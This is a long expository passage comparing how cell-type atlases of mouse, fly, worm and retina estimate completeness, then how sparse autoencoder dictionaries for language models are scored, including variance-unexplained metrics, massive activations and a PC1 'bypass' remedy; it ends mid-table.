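Bhaduri, Nowakowski and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of cell types in a mouse brain single-cell atlas*, subsampled a public dataset from the sequencing company 10x Genomics, which covered 1.3 million cells from the brain of a mouse embryo shortly before birth. Quality checks left 1,219,103 cells. The team's server could not handle much more than 100,000 at a time, so they drew nine random sets of 101,592 cells and repeatedly halved them, down to about 6,000. They clustered each subset from scratch and compared the results with the company's clustering of the full dataset.

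Their main measure is cluster preservation, the largest share of an original cluster's cells in the subset that end up together in one new cluster. If 70 of a cluster's 100 cells in the subset are in one new cluster, 20 in another and 10 in a third, its preservation is 0.70.

Average preservation rose with the number of cells and levelled off at about 0.70 once the sample reached roughly 25,000 cells. The team concluded that 50,000 randomly chosen cells are enough to recover most of the biologically interpretable cell types in the full dataset. They advised atlas builders with limited money to profile more animals or more ages at lower coverage, and then enrich for the rare populations of interest. They found a similar pattern in about 225,000 cells from various mouse organs. There, as few as 7,000 cells reproduced the main clusters, probably because the largest differences were between organs.

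The plateau at 0.70 rather than 1 means that about 30% of the cells did not consistently end up with their original cluster. Bhaduri and colleagues suspect that divisions finer than this may reflect technical noise, and they acknowledge that the score can't be used to tell which of two clusterings is more accurate. The score also does not penalise merging. If a subset is too small to separate a rare type from a common neighbour, all the cells of both types can end up in one new cluster, and both original clusters then score 1. A subset can therefore score highly even when it loses the distinctions that a larger census is supposed to reveal.

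The team's test on a rare type, Cajal-Retzius cells, was less reassuring. These cells help to organise the layers of the developing cortex, and they made up 20,550 cells of the full dataset, or 1.7%. The team clustered them repeatedly on their own and found 18 clusters, which had not reached saturation by its measures. The gene *Foxg1*, a known marker of where the cells originate, stopped distinguishing particular clusters in subsets smaller than one twenty-fourth of the data. The subset of that size contained 815 Cajal-Retzius cells.

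It is hard to say how much the missing subtypes matter. Some of the 18 clusters differed mainly in mitochondrial content, which often indicates a damaged cell, and nine had no clear markers. Bhaduri and colleagues leave open whether those nine are real. They warn that finding populations below 1% may take far more cells than their main estimate.

Their 50,000 cells and the 4.4 million nuclei of the Langlieb atlas suit very different levels of detail. A random sample of 50,000 nuclei from that atlas would include, on average, about one nucleus from a cluster of 95. A cluster would need about 1,300 nuclei to contribute an average of 15. A sample can therefore be large enough to identify broad classes of cell but far too small to produce a list of 5,000 clusters.

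Like the retrospective calculation, subsampling can't detect cell types that are missing from the full dataset. Those types are also missing from every subset, so they can't lower the preservation score. The plateau shows that the full dataset contains more cells than are needed to identify its main clusters, but it doesn't show whether a dataset ten times larger would have revealed more clusters.

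### Completeness in newer atlases

Several atlases from 2025 and 2026 describe their completeness in other terms. *A high-resolution atlas of the brain predicts lineage and birth order* reports an average coverage of 9.8× for the central brain of the fruit fly. Its combined sample of 329,466 neurons is 9.8 times the number in one central brain, which must therefore have about 34,000. The team's own first dataset reached only about 1.6×, so they added published data from other laboratories.

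Coverage avoids the circularity because the smallest possible type has one neuron per brain, regardless of what anyone has found so far. If the sampling were random, a given neuron would be missing from the data with probability e^(−1.6), or 20%, at 1.6× coverage and e^(−9.8), or about 0.006%, at 9.8×. Out of 34,000 neurons, nearly 7,000 would be missing in the first case and about two in the second. The chance of capturing at least five copies of a given neuron would rise from about 2% to 97%. These figures assume that every neuron is equally easy to capture and has a counterpart in every fly.

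Mouse atlases have much lower coverage than fly atlases. The Langlieb atlas has a coverage of about 0.03×, so a type with a single cell per brain would have only a 3% chance of supplying a nucleus. Reaching 9.8× would take about 1.4 billion nuclei. Mouse atlases can still be very informative because their builders are mostly looking for types with hundreds or thousands of cells, but these atlases cannot rule out the smallest types, as a fly atlas nearly can.

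The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026) reports on an atlas of the primate basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. The atlas has 61 consensus cell groups, based on 1.8 million nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets. Peter Strick, a neurobiologist who did not take part, compared it to the parts list in a kit, which a buyer checks "to make sure that everything’s there". The comparison describes how the atlas can be used better than it describes how complete the atlas is, because atlas builders, unlike a kit's maker, do not know in advance which parts should be on the list.

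If each species supplied about 600,000 nuclei and four were enough to form a cluster, a type would need to make up about one nucleus in 77,000 to have a 95% chance of supplying at least four. This detection limit is a share of the sorted nuclei, not of the original tissue. The *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia* reports that nuclei were sorted so that about 70% came from neurons. If neurons were half of the original tissue, sorting would make each neuronal type 1.4 times as common in the sample and each non-neuronal type only 0.6 times as common. As a share of the tissue, the detection limit would then be lower for neurons than for other cells.

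*A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* describes the atlases from this programme as versioned reference frameworks, which implies that their makers expect to revise them. *A resource for whole-body gene expression map of human tissues*, which identifies 81 cell types across the body, explicitly describes its brain data as incomplete and explains that sampling every brain cell type well would take enormous numbers of nuclei.

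The paper's evidence is a comparison with bulk tissue, in which biologists measure the RNA of a whole piece of brain without separating the cells. The bulk measurements agreed poorly with those from single nuclei, and the paper attributes this to missing cells. The comparison is useful because bulk tissue includes RNA from cells that never made it into the single-nucleus data. But it can't show how many types are missing. A nucleus lacks the RNA in the rest of the cell, so the two measurements would differ somewhat even if no types were missing, and very rare types would contribute too little RNA to make a visible difference.

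*A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories* emphasises agreement between studies instead. It combines about 2.2 million cells from 156 donors and nine studies, and finds that cell types were highly replicable across the studies. This agreement is good evidence that the listed types are real, and a type that one study missed by chance may well appear in another. But if all nine studies lost the same fragile cells while preparing the tissue, their lists would still agree.

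## Cell types missed for reasons other than chance, and the question of what counts as a type

The formulas for unseen types and for detection limits treat a census as a random sample of the brain's cells. But biologists cut out pieces of tissue, break them up and discard cell profiles that look low-quality, and each step removes some types more than others.

If a type makes up a fraction p of the tissue, and its cells survive preparation at s times the average rate, it makes up about sp of the sample. A type with a low survival rate therefore needs more cells in the tissue to be detected. The calculation by Langlieb and colleagues, at its published settings, gives a detection limit of roughly 3,400 cells in a mouse brain. For a type whose cells survive at a tenth of the average rate, the limit would be about 34,000. A sample ten times larger would bring the limit back to 3,400, but no sample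 is large enough to detect a type whose cells never survive preparation.

### Cells that never reach the data

For a type found only in tissue nobody collected, s is zero. The best measurement of this loss comes from the fruit fly, whose brain is small enough for researchers to trace every neuron in electron microscope images. They assign types by shape and connections instead of gene expression. The first large tracing, called the hemibrain, covered most of one half of the central brain and parts of one optic lobe, which processes vision. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, then sorted the neurons of an entire fly brain into 8,453 types. Of these, 4,581 were new. Most of the new types came from regions outside the hemibrain, so tracing more neurons inside it would not have revealed those.

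The choice of animals can also cause a census to miss cell types. Yao and colleagues found four small clusters specific to male mice and one specific to females in their whole-brain atlas. A census of females alone would have missed the four male clusters however many cells it included.

Other cells are in the collected tissue but don't survive the enzyme treatment and pipetting. *Single-nucleus and single-cell transcriptomes compared in matched cortical cell types* (Bakken, Hodge and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples from the mouse cortex: fast-firing inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin, and layer 5 neurons that send their fibres out of the cortex. Both appear less often than expected in samples of whole cells, so researchers have to enrich the samples for them. In adult human cortex, non-neuronal cells survive better than neurons.

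Yao and colleagues suspect similar losses of Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellum, and of large motor neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain. To compensate, they added 1,687 nuclei from the midbrain and hindbrain, spread over 33 clusters. These nuclei make up about one in 2,400 of the final atlas's profiles but appear in one in 160 of its clusters. They still warn that the atlas may not fully represent the cell types in these regions. Losing cells there is a particular problem because Langlieb and colleagues found more cell types in the midbrain than in any other major region, followed by the hypothalamus and the two parts of the hindbrain.

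Using nuclei instead of whole cells changes which types go missing. *Systematic assessment of tissue dissociation and storage biases* compared methods on mouse kidney and found that the data from nuclei contained too few of three immune cell types: T cells, B cells and natural killer cells. Freezing whole cells after separating them caused a major loss of epithelial types, which line the kidney's tubes. There is no reason to expect brain tissue to be free of such losses, though the types affected will differ.

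### Profiles removed as junk

Quality control can also remove real types. Yao and colleagues discarded 43% of the profiles made with the newer of their two sequencing kits and 29% of those made with the older one. They used stricter thresholds than is usual in the field and think the filtering probably depleted some types more than others.

They then flagged 1,134 whole clusters, with 191,671 profiles, as noise. This is about a fifth as many clusters as the finished atlas contains. Most were probably junk, but a real type could fail either of the main tests:

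- A cluster counted as a doublet if its gene expression looked like a mixture of two other clusters that were not closely related. A real type that shares the markers of two distant types would look the same.
- A cluster counted as a degraded copy of another if it was smaller, had at most one gene that was more active than in the other, and either had half as much RNA or scored much lower for quality. A rare type of small cell with one distinctive gene could meet all of these conditions.

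Collecting more cells doesn't help with either test, because a larger sample would contain more cells of the rejected type and the same rule would reject them too.

### Types that gene expression does not separate

Some cells are captured intact but not identified as a separate type, because they differ from another type in shape or wiring but not in measured gene expression. Bipolar cells, for example, carry signals from the eye's light receptors to its output neurons. *Ancient origin of the rod bipolar cell pathway in the vertebrate retina* found 23 types of them in adult zebrafish by gene expression, whereas an earlier study had found 32 by shape and connections.

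The nine extra types may not be real. The zebrafish retina is specialised by region, so one type may take different shapes in different places, and an anatomist would then count it more than once. In chicks the discrepancy is reversed, with 22 types of bipolar cell by gene expression and 15 by shape, so neither method always gives the higher count.

### How many types are in the motor cortex?

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, examined how much the number of types depends on the data and the analysis. They profiled more than 500,000 cells in nine datasets. Seven recorded gene expression, one recorded DNA methylation (chemical marks that help control genes), and one recorded which stretches of DNA were accessible.

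The motor cortex team first clustered random subsets of each dataset. They kept the resolution, which controls how readily the algorithm splits a group, fixed. The number of neuronal clusters grew with the logarithm of the number of cells, and relatively few new ones appeared after about 80,000 cells. The relationship was similar for all measurement methods.

If the number of clusters follows a + b log n, it keeps growing without limit, even though the curve flattens enough to look like saturation. Going from 80,000 to 160,000 cells adds as many clusters as going from 8,000 to 16,000, but takes ten times as many extra cells. The curve also can't show whether an additional cluster is a newly found population or half of an old one.

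The team therefore tested how many clusters were useful for predicting data that had played no part in the clustering:

1. Divide the genes into two sets, and cluster all the cells using only the first set.
2. Divide the cells into a training group and a test group.
3. In each cluster, average the second set of genes over the training cells.
4. Use these averages to predict the second set of genes in the test cells, and calculate the mean squared error.

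The prediction error is smallest at an intermediate number of clusters. Too few clusters make the predictions coarse because each average mixes unlike cells, and too many make the averages noisy because each comes from only a handful of cells.

The best number of clusters depends on the size of the dataset. Suppose a cluster of m training cells consists of two equal groups whose average expression of a gene differs by d, and individual cells vary around their group's average with variance σ². Keeping the groups together adds d²/4 to the squared error. Splitting them adds about σ²/m, because each average is then calculated from half as many cells. Splitting therefore improves the predictions if m is more than 4σ²/d². If d is a tenth of σ, the cluster must have more than 400 cells for splitting to help.

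With enough cells, any difference in expression, however slight, can justify a split, even if the variation is gradual and has no natural boundary. Consistent with this, the largest gene-expression datasets supported up to about 600 clusters, though the team thinks some probably divide continuous variation within a type. The error curves had no sharp minimum, and a broad range of cluster counts gave about equally low error.

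Comparisons between datasets gave lower numbers. In one comparison, the team scored how well clusters from separately analysed datasets matched, with 0.5 meaning chance and 1 a perfect match. The table shows how much the counts for the same piece of cortex varied.

| Basis of the count | Types or clusters |
|---|---|
| Open DNA alone | 33 |
| DNA methylation alone | 42 |
| Gene expression, methylation and open DNA combined | 56 |
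| Clusters scoring above 0.7 in at least two gene-expression datasets | 70 |
| Most clusters supported when testing joint clusters on a single dataset | About 100 |
| Seven gene-expression datasets clustered together | 116 |
| Most clusters supported within a single large dataset | About 600 |

The team concluded that the data support from about 30 to 116 types, and that discrete types may be the wrong description at the finest level. The lower counts partly reflect weaker data, since the methylation dataset had fewer than 10,000 cells and the open-DNA dataset recorded little about each cell. But the highest count would probably rise again with a larger dataset.

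### Two whole-brain atlases with similar totals

The two whole-brain atlases of 2023 have similar numbers of clusters, 4,998 and 5,322, a difference of about 6%, but the teams used different rules to separate them. Langlieb and colleagues required three marker genes in each direction to separate a group from its siblings, whereas Yao and colleagues required at least eight genes to separate any pair of clusters. The teams also used different definitions of a marker gene and different methods of sample preparation, so the similar totals may be partly a coincidence.

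Atlases with similar totals may also list different clusters. When French and colleagues tested the clusters of each atlas against the other, most could not be used to distinguish between their two closest counterparts. *Advances in the Comprehensive Tree Shrew Brain Atlas* lists another atlas of the whole mouse brain with 308 clusters, about one for every 17 in the Yao atlas.

The counts are not arbitrary, though, because they don't depend only on the number of cells profiled. Yao and colleagues profiled far more cells from the cortex and related structures than from the hypothalamus, midbrain or hindbrain, but found more clusters in each of those three regions. They are also the most diverse regions in the Langlieb atlas. A comparison between regions that uses one clustering rule is therefore more trustworthy than a total for the whole brain.

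The broader groups are also more reliable than the clusters. Yao and colleagues trained a classifier on some of the cells and used it to label the rest, with a median accuracy of 98% for the 338 subclasses and 87% for the 5,322 clusters. They write that "not every cluster may represent a true cell type".

### Checking the list against intact tissue

Biologists can check for damage from breaking up the tissue by measuring cells in place. In *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) imaged the RNA of more than 1,100 genes in thin slices from four mouse brains, covering about 10 million cells. They labelled each cell according to the most similar cells in the Yao atlas and found 5,275 of the atlas's 5,322 clusters, or 99%.

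This does not show that the atlas contains 99% of the types in the tissue. Zhang and colleagues chose the genes to distinguish the clusters already on the list, and they could only assign labels from that list. A cell of an unlisted type would have received either the label of a similar listed type or a low confidence score. At the cluster level, 26% of the cells scored too low for further analysis. Some of them may belong to unlisted types, but a poor measurement or a choice between two nearly identical clusters would also lower the score.

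The images are better evidence that the listed types are real. The clustering used gene expression, not position, yet Yao and colleagues found that every subclass has its own characteristic location. In the Langlieb atlas, 60% of the clusters the team could place were confined to three or fewer small regions. Clusters made by randomly splitting a uniform population would all be scattered over the same area.

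Agreement with an unrelated method is a stronger test for missing types. *Classification of Mouse Retinal Bipolar Cells* describes how anatomists counted the types in the mouse. They started with ten, split one into two and another into three, and then added two new ones, the second of which has no dendrites (the branches that receive signals). This gave 15 types, the same number another team found from gene expression. A type missing from both lists would have to resemble a listed type in both shape and gene expression, or be too rare for either method to find.

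### Counting every neuron

Researchers who sequence the neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* can check their results against a complete list, which does not exist for the mouse. Anatomists have traced all 302 neurons of the adult hermaphrodite and grouped them into 118 classes.

Taylor, Olson and colleagues (2025), in *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system*, did this for larvae in the first stage of growth. By the end of that stage, 113 of the 118 classes should be present. The team found 111 of those 113 (98%) and identified the two missing classes, DVB and PDB.

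Chance can't explain the two missing neurons. The data include 89,073 neurons, or about 295 for each of the 302 in a worm. With random sampling at that depth, the probability of missing a given neuron is e^(−295), which is practically zero, so a calculation based on the number of cells would not have revealed the problem. Both missing neurons are born late in the first larval stage, and the team collected larvae from the middle of that stage onwards. The team also found no cells from the lineage that produces DVB.

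Gene expression also divided the neurons differently than anatomy did. Taylor and colleagues found 126 classes, because some anatomical classes split into two or more. But several subclasses of motor neuron that are distinct in adults had not yet separated in the larvae. The number of types found therefore depends on the animal's age as well as the method.

In the fruit fly, the full count revealed a different problem with the earlier sample, which was that many of the types proposed from it were hard to find again. The hemibrain team had proposed 5,235 types from the neurons' shapes. Schlegel and colleagues treated each type as a prediction and looked for the same group of cells in both halves of the new brain. They found 2,920 types (56%) unambiguously and another 664 (13%) only after merging or splitting, but could not reliably identify the remaining 1,651 (32%).

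The team estimates that 99% of hemibrain neurons have a closely similar neuron in the second brain, so the cells themselves were not missing. Many of the failed matches involved a series of very similar types, where a neuron in one brain could match two or three types in the other. Some neurons were hard to match because the edge of the hemibrain had cut them off, but this was apparently not the main reason. Most of the unmatched types probably reflected differences between individual flies. The earlier list was therefore too finely divided in the regions it covered, as well as too short because it lacked whole regions.

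Tiny types are common in the fly brain. Among the types that Schlegel and colleagues matched across brains, 59% consist of a single neuron in each half of the brain. Nobody knows whether the mouse brain also has many tiny types, and we could not find out from a census that samples 3% of its cells.

### Making rare cells common

If a rare type belongs to a broader group that biologists can recognise in advance, they can collect only that group. Suppose the group makes up 5% of a tissue and the rare type makes up 1% of the group. A random sample of the tissue needs 100,000 cells to contain 50 of the rare type on average, while a sample of the group alone needs 5,000.

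Dissection can also change the proportions of cell types in a sample. Langlieb and colleagues dissected 92 locations. If a census took equal numbers of cells from that many locations, a region with 0.1% of the brain's cells would supply about 1.1% of the sample, and types found only in that region would be about eleven times as common in the sample as in the brain.

*Revealing cellular and molecular complexity of the central nervous system* reports that an unsorted survey of 44,808 mouse retinal cells produced 39 classes for the whole retina. Another team then used mice whose bipolar cells all make a green fluorescent protein, so that a machine could pick out the glowing cells. According to *Cartography of Genomic Interactions Enables Deep Analysis of Single-Cell Expression Data*, this team found 15 types among 27,499 bipolar cells, including every previously known type and two new ones.

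*Comprehensive single-cell atlas of the mouse retina* later assembled 147,700 bipolar cells, more than five times as many as before, and found no sign of another type. This is good evidence that the list of 15 types is close to complete for types that differ in gene expression as much as these 15 do.

The same data also show how strongly a sorting method can affect a count. For two of the 15 types, BC1A and BC1B, more than 90% of the cells came from the earlier study, which supplied only 19,800 of the 147,700 cells overall. A bipolar cell from that study was therefore at least 58 times as likely to be a BC1A as one from the other samples, and the same holds for BC1B. The atlas suggests a possible cause: researchers had sorted most of the new cells differently, by keeping cells without a surface protein called CD73. If the newer method had come first, both types would have looked extremely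 rare.

Sorting for one group of cells also loses others. Six of the seven gene-expression datasets from the motor cortex were enriched for neurons, and 30 of the 116 types, all either non-neuronal or extremely rare, were absent from at least one dataset. A missing-mass estimate from a sorted sample applies to the sorted cells, not to the tissue they came from.

### A percentage needs a rule for telling types apart

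Even with a perfect sample, no one can calculate what percentage of cell types has been found until they decide which differences make cells separate types. A hypothetical list of 100 motor cortex types would be at most 86% complete if the true number is 116 and at most 17% complete if it is 600. If the number is 30, the list contains at least 70 types too many. Coverage also depends on this decision, because a cell from an unlisted subtype of a listed type counts as covered only if subtypes aren't treated as separate types.

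The same ambiguity arises in the roundworm, even though biologists know every cell. *A full-body transcription factor expression atlas with completely resolved cell identities in C. elegans* notes that earlier atlases distinguished only about half as many expression profiles as there are cells. Biologists consider those atlases robust because matching cells on the left and right sides have nearly the same gene expression. The atlases are about half complete if each cell needs its own entry, but much more complete if matching cells can share one.

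Schlegel and colleagues responded to the failures in the fly with an explicit rule that cells form a type if each has closer matches in another fly's brain than anywhere in its own. The rule excludes distinctions found in only one animal and lets researchers test a proposed type. It also means that nobody can determine from a single brain how complete a list of types is.

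## Fraction of variance unexplained, and how it can mislead

Interpretability researchers can score a dictionary without deciding what counts as a separate feature. They compare each activation x with the autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ and report how much is left over. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) ÷ (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

Here x̄ is the average activation over the dataset. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the denominator as the error from always predicting the mean. If the average squared distance from the mean is 200 and the dictionary's average squared error is 30, the FVU is 15% and the explained variance is 85%. The FVU is above 100% if the dictionary's error is larger than the error from always predicting the mean.

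Fraction of variance unexplained averages squared errors, so it gives some features far more weight than others. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length a to a fraction p of tokens, independently of other features and at right angles to them. It contributes p(1 − p)a² to the variance, and about the same to the error if the dictionary misses it. Doubling the feature's length quadruples its weight, and halving its frequency roughly halves its weight if the feature is rare. A feature that occurs on one token in a million has about a hundredth the weight of one that occurs on one token in a hundred, even if it is ten times as long.

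The score also depends on the denominator. Dividing by the average of ‖x‖² instead of the variance adds ‖x̄‖², the squared length of the mean, to the denominator. If ‖x̄‖² is three times the variance, this cuts the score to a quarter for the same dictionary.

### The rise in prediction loss

FVU does not measure what the rest of the network does with an activation. To measure that, researchers run the language model, replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. This loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

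In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) did this with a dictionary for the middle of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The loss rose by 0.081, from 3.96 to 4.04, which is equivalent to multiplying the probability of every correct token by about 0.92.

Some researchers convert the increase into a percentage called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_reconstructed) ÷ (L_ablated − L_original)

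L_ablated is the loss after the activation is ablated, for example by setting it to zero or to its mean. The more the ablation raises the loss, the higher the same dictionary scores. If ablation left GPT-2 assigning equal probability to each of its 50,257 possible tokens, L_ablated would be 10.8 and the dictionary would recover 98.8% of the loss. Delisle and Tan also tried a much milder ablation, which fixed a single direction of the activation at its average value and raised the loss by 0.80. Against that baseline, the same dictionary recovers only about 90%. McDougall and colleagues report FVU alongside the increase in loss caused by using the dictionary, which doesn't depend on the choice of ablation.

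The two measures often disagree:

- McDougall and colleagues found similar FVU at three places in each layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, but a consistently larger rise in loss at one of them, the residual stream. This is the running total of what all layers so far have computed, so replacing it affects more of the model's work than replacing the output of one component.
- In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 in a small Qwen model barely changed the explained variance but generally reduced the damage to predictions.
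- *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) covers dictionaries trained to preserve the model's predictions instead of its activations. Compared with ordinary dictionaries that caused a similar rise in loss, they were significantly worse at reproducing the directions of activations.

A high FVU can therefore come with fairly good predictions. But a small rise in loss is weak evidence that nothing important is missing, because the loss is also an average over tokens. If losing a feature raised the loss by 5 on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.000005.

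### One direction can hold nearly all the variance

Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions on a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. Early layers write them to create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive attention not needed elsewhere. These extreme values make activations vary far more along one direction than along any other. The direction of greatest variance is called the first principal component (PC1), and Delisle and Tan write w₁ for its share of the total variance. In the middle layers of their ten models, w₁ ranges from about 70% to 99.9%.

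The squared error splits exactly into a part along PC1 and a part at right angles to it, so

FVU_total = w₁ × FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) × FVU_outside

Autoencoders reproduce PC1 almost perfectly because errors there are so costly. In these experiments, errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Dropping that term gives

FVU_outside ≈ FVU_total ÷ (1 − w₁)

The most extreme case is Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries of 14,336 latents for a middle layer, with up to 64 active per token. The calculation is easier to follow if the total variance is 100,000 units:

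1. PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance, or 99,888 units. All the other directions together hold 112.
2. The dictionary leaves 0.037% of the total unexplained, or 37 units. Its explained variance is therefore 99.96%.
3. Nearly all of those 37 units lie outside PC1, and 37 out of 112 is 33%.

A dictionary that reproduced only PC1 would explain 99.89% of the variance. The other latents together raise this figure to just 99.96%.

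Qwen depends heavily on PC1, which could justify the weight PC1 gets. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But PC1 carries very little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment, topic or emotion of short texts from Qwen's activations. Average accuracy was 86% with the whole activation, 86% with PC1 removed, and 39% with PC1 alone, not far above guessing. The 33% is therefore the more relevant figure for anyone who wants to know which concepts a dictionary has missed.

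Leaving out the first token of each text solves the problem in some models. It reduces w₁ from 97% to 3% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 99.7% in Qwen, where massive activations also occur later in the text. The dictionary's failures extend beyond tokens with exceptionally large activations, since it still left 28% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained when Delisle and Tan dropped all such tokens from Qwen in a separate test.

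The table compares four of the models. Pythia is a family of models built for research.

| Model | Variance on PC1 (w₁) | Total variance unexplained | Variance outside PC1 unexplained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

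The Gemma dictionary's total FVU is 180 times the Qwen dictionary's, yet it does less damage to predictions. FVU outside PC1 matches the damage better, since GPT-2 and Gemma have the two lowest values in both columns. It still doesn't predict the damage precisely, and the same rise in loss may not mean the same thing in models of different quality.

These percentages describe fairly small dictionaries. Each has four latents per dimension of the activation and was trained on data from 5 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the dictionaries of Bricken and colleagues. Larger dictionaries would probably leave less variance unexplained, but the same arithmetic would hide the error.

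### The most important latents change between runs

Massive activations also distort the ranking of latents by importance. Delisle and Tan set each latent to zero in turn and ranked the latents by how much the loss rose. They then retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point. They counted a latent as shared if some latent in the other dictionary pointed in a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

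In five of the ten models, the most important latents were less reproducible than latents chosen at random, the opposite of what one would expect. On average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with an expected 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

This happens because one direction can be built from others in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 has the value a on some token, and two latents point 60° to either side of it. If each latent has the value a, their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel and their sum is exactly a along PC1. Removing one of them leaves a squared error of a², as large as the whole signal, and three quarters of that error is perpendicular to PC1, where there was no signal. The latent therefore looks essential, even though a second training run can reproduce PC1 equally well with a different pair.

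Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles. Each model has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its live latents. In four models, they removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. This did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, which is what we would expect if broken cancellation caused the damage.

FVU doesn't detect any of this, because every combination of tiles reproduces PC1 equally well. A flat FVU curve during training also doesn't show that a dictionary has settled. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, reconstruction loss levelled off by the 20th pass through the data in a small model trained on arithmetic modulo 113, but agreement between the directions found in different runs was still rising more than 1,000 passes later.

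### What removing PC1 fixes

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass, which subtracts the PC1 part of each activation, trains the autoencoder on the rest, and adds PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the models where the top latents had been less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% with bypass.

In Qwen, the unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 fell from 33.0% to 21.8%, and the increase in loss shrank by 44%. The improvement barely showed in the usual score, total explained variance, which went from 99.96% to 99.98%. One reason for the gain is that the original dictionary used about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 whenever a massive activation occurred.

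Someone who only needs a better ranking has easier options. Excluding latents that point partly along PC1 makes the top 50 about as reproducible as bypass does, without retraining. Adding a penalty on the size of latent values also works, because tiles need larger values than a single latent aligned with PC1. In GPT-2, the penalty raised sharing among the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

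The new rankings were more useful in at least one practical test. Delisle and Tan edited five latents from the top 50 to try to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Qwen or Pythia-1.4B. After bypass, it worked 7% of the time in GPT-2, 2% in Qwen and 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

Bypass improves the dictionary's completeness much less. Outside Qwen, it reduced the error beyond PC1 by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its previous value, and 11% to 28% of the variance beyond PC1 remained unexplained across the models. Only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred between runs, much as before. Classifiers using 20 latents improved or worsened by at most one percentage point on average. The last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 holds only 11% of the variance, did not have the problem that bypass is meant to fix.

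The corrected score also keeps FVU's bias towards large directions and common tokens, so it can't show how many rare features have no latent.

### Are reconstruction errors worse than random ones?

FVU can be a poor guide to how much a dictionary harms the model, because errors of equal size can do unequal damage. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported evidence of this from GPT-2. He replaced activations with their reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more, as measured by KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Gurnee described the reconstruction errors as pathological.

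Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but disputed the comparison. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so most of a random step is probably in directions the model rarely uses. Gurnee had recognised this possible problem himself.

An earlier attempt at a fairer baseline, by Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, moved each activation x towards the activation t of another token. Lee and Heimersheim found that this step, t − x, also subtracts part of the original activation, which is damaging in itself. They instead moved x in the direction x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two unrelated activations. They also tried a version with artificial activations that had the same mean and correlations as real ones.

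With these baselines, random steps generally did about as much damage as reconstruction errors of the same size. The match was close at layer 6, in the middle of the model, but varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later said the effect had disappeared, which somewhat overstates the evidence.

Other experiments also suggest that reconstructions are not especially abnormal. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded when the model's response changed fastest. On average, this happened at step 51.6 when the target was a real activation, 53.3 when it was a reconstruction and 65.0 when it was random. Engels and colleagues found that the linearly predictable part of the reconstruction error and the remainder each raised the loss in proportion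 to its size.

Gurnee's measurements have therefore held up, but "pathological" was probably the wrong word. Errors do more damage than steps in arbitrary directions because they lie in directions that the model uses. This is not very reassuring about what a dictionary leaves out. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two activations is a mixture of features, so an error that does as much damage as a step along that difference is about as disruptive as adding and removing real features at random.

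The damage per unit of error also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. Lee and Heimersheim scaled the errors of different dictionaries to various lengths. Errors from dictionaries trained to preserve the model's predictions had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the damage rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at the layer they tested are about 82 apart on average. A dictionary trained this way can have a poor FVU because its errors accumulate where they do little damage.

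### Figures for released dictionaries

Google's Gemma Scope 2, released in 2025, has dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Delisle and Tan tested some of the dictionaries for the 1-billion-parameter model, along with dictionaries from other groups. The table shows some of their results. The first percentage is a share of the total variance around the mean, and the second is a share of the variance outside PC1.

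| Dictionary | Model and layer | Latents | L0 | Total variance unexplained | Variance outside PC1 unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
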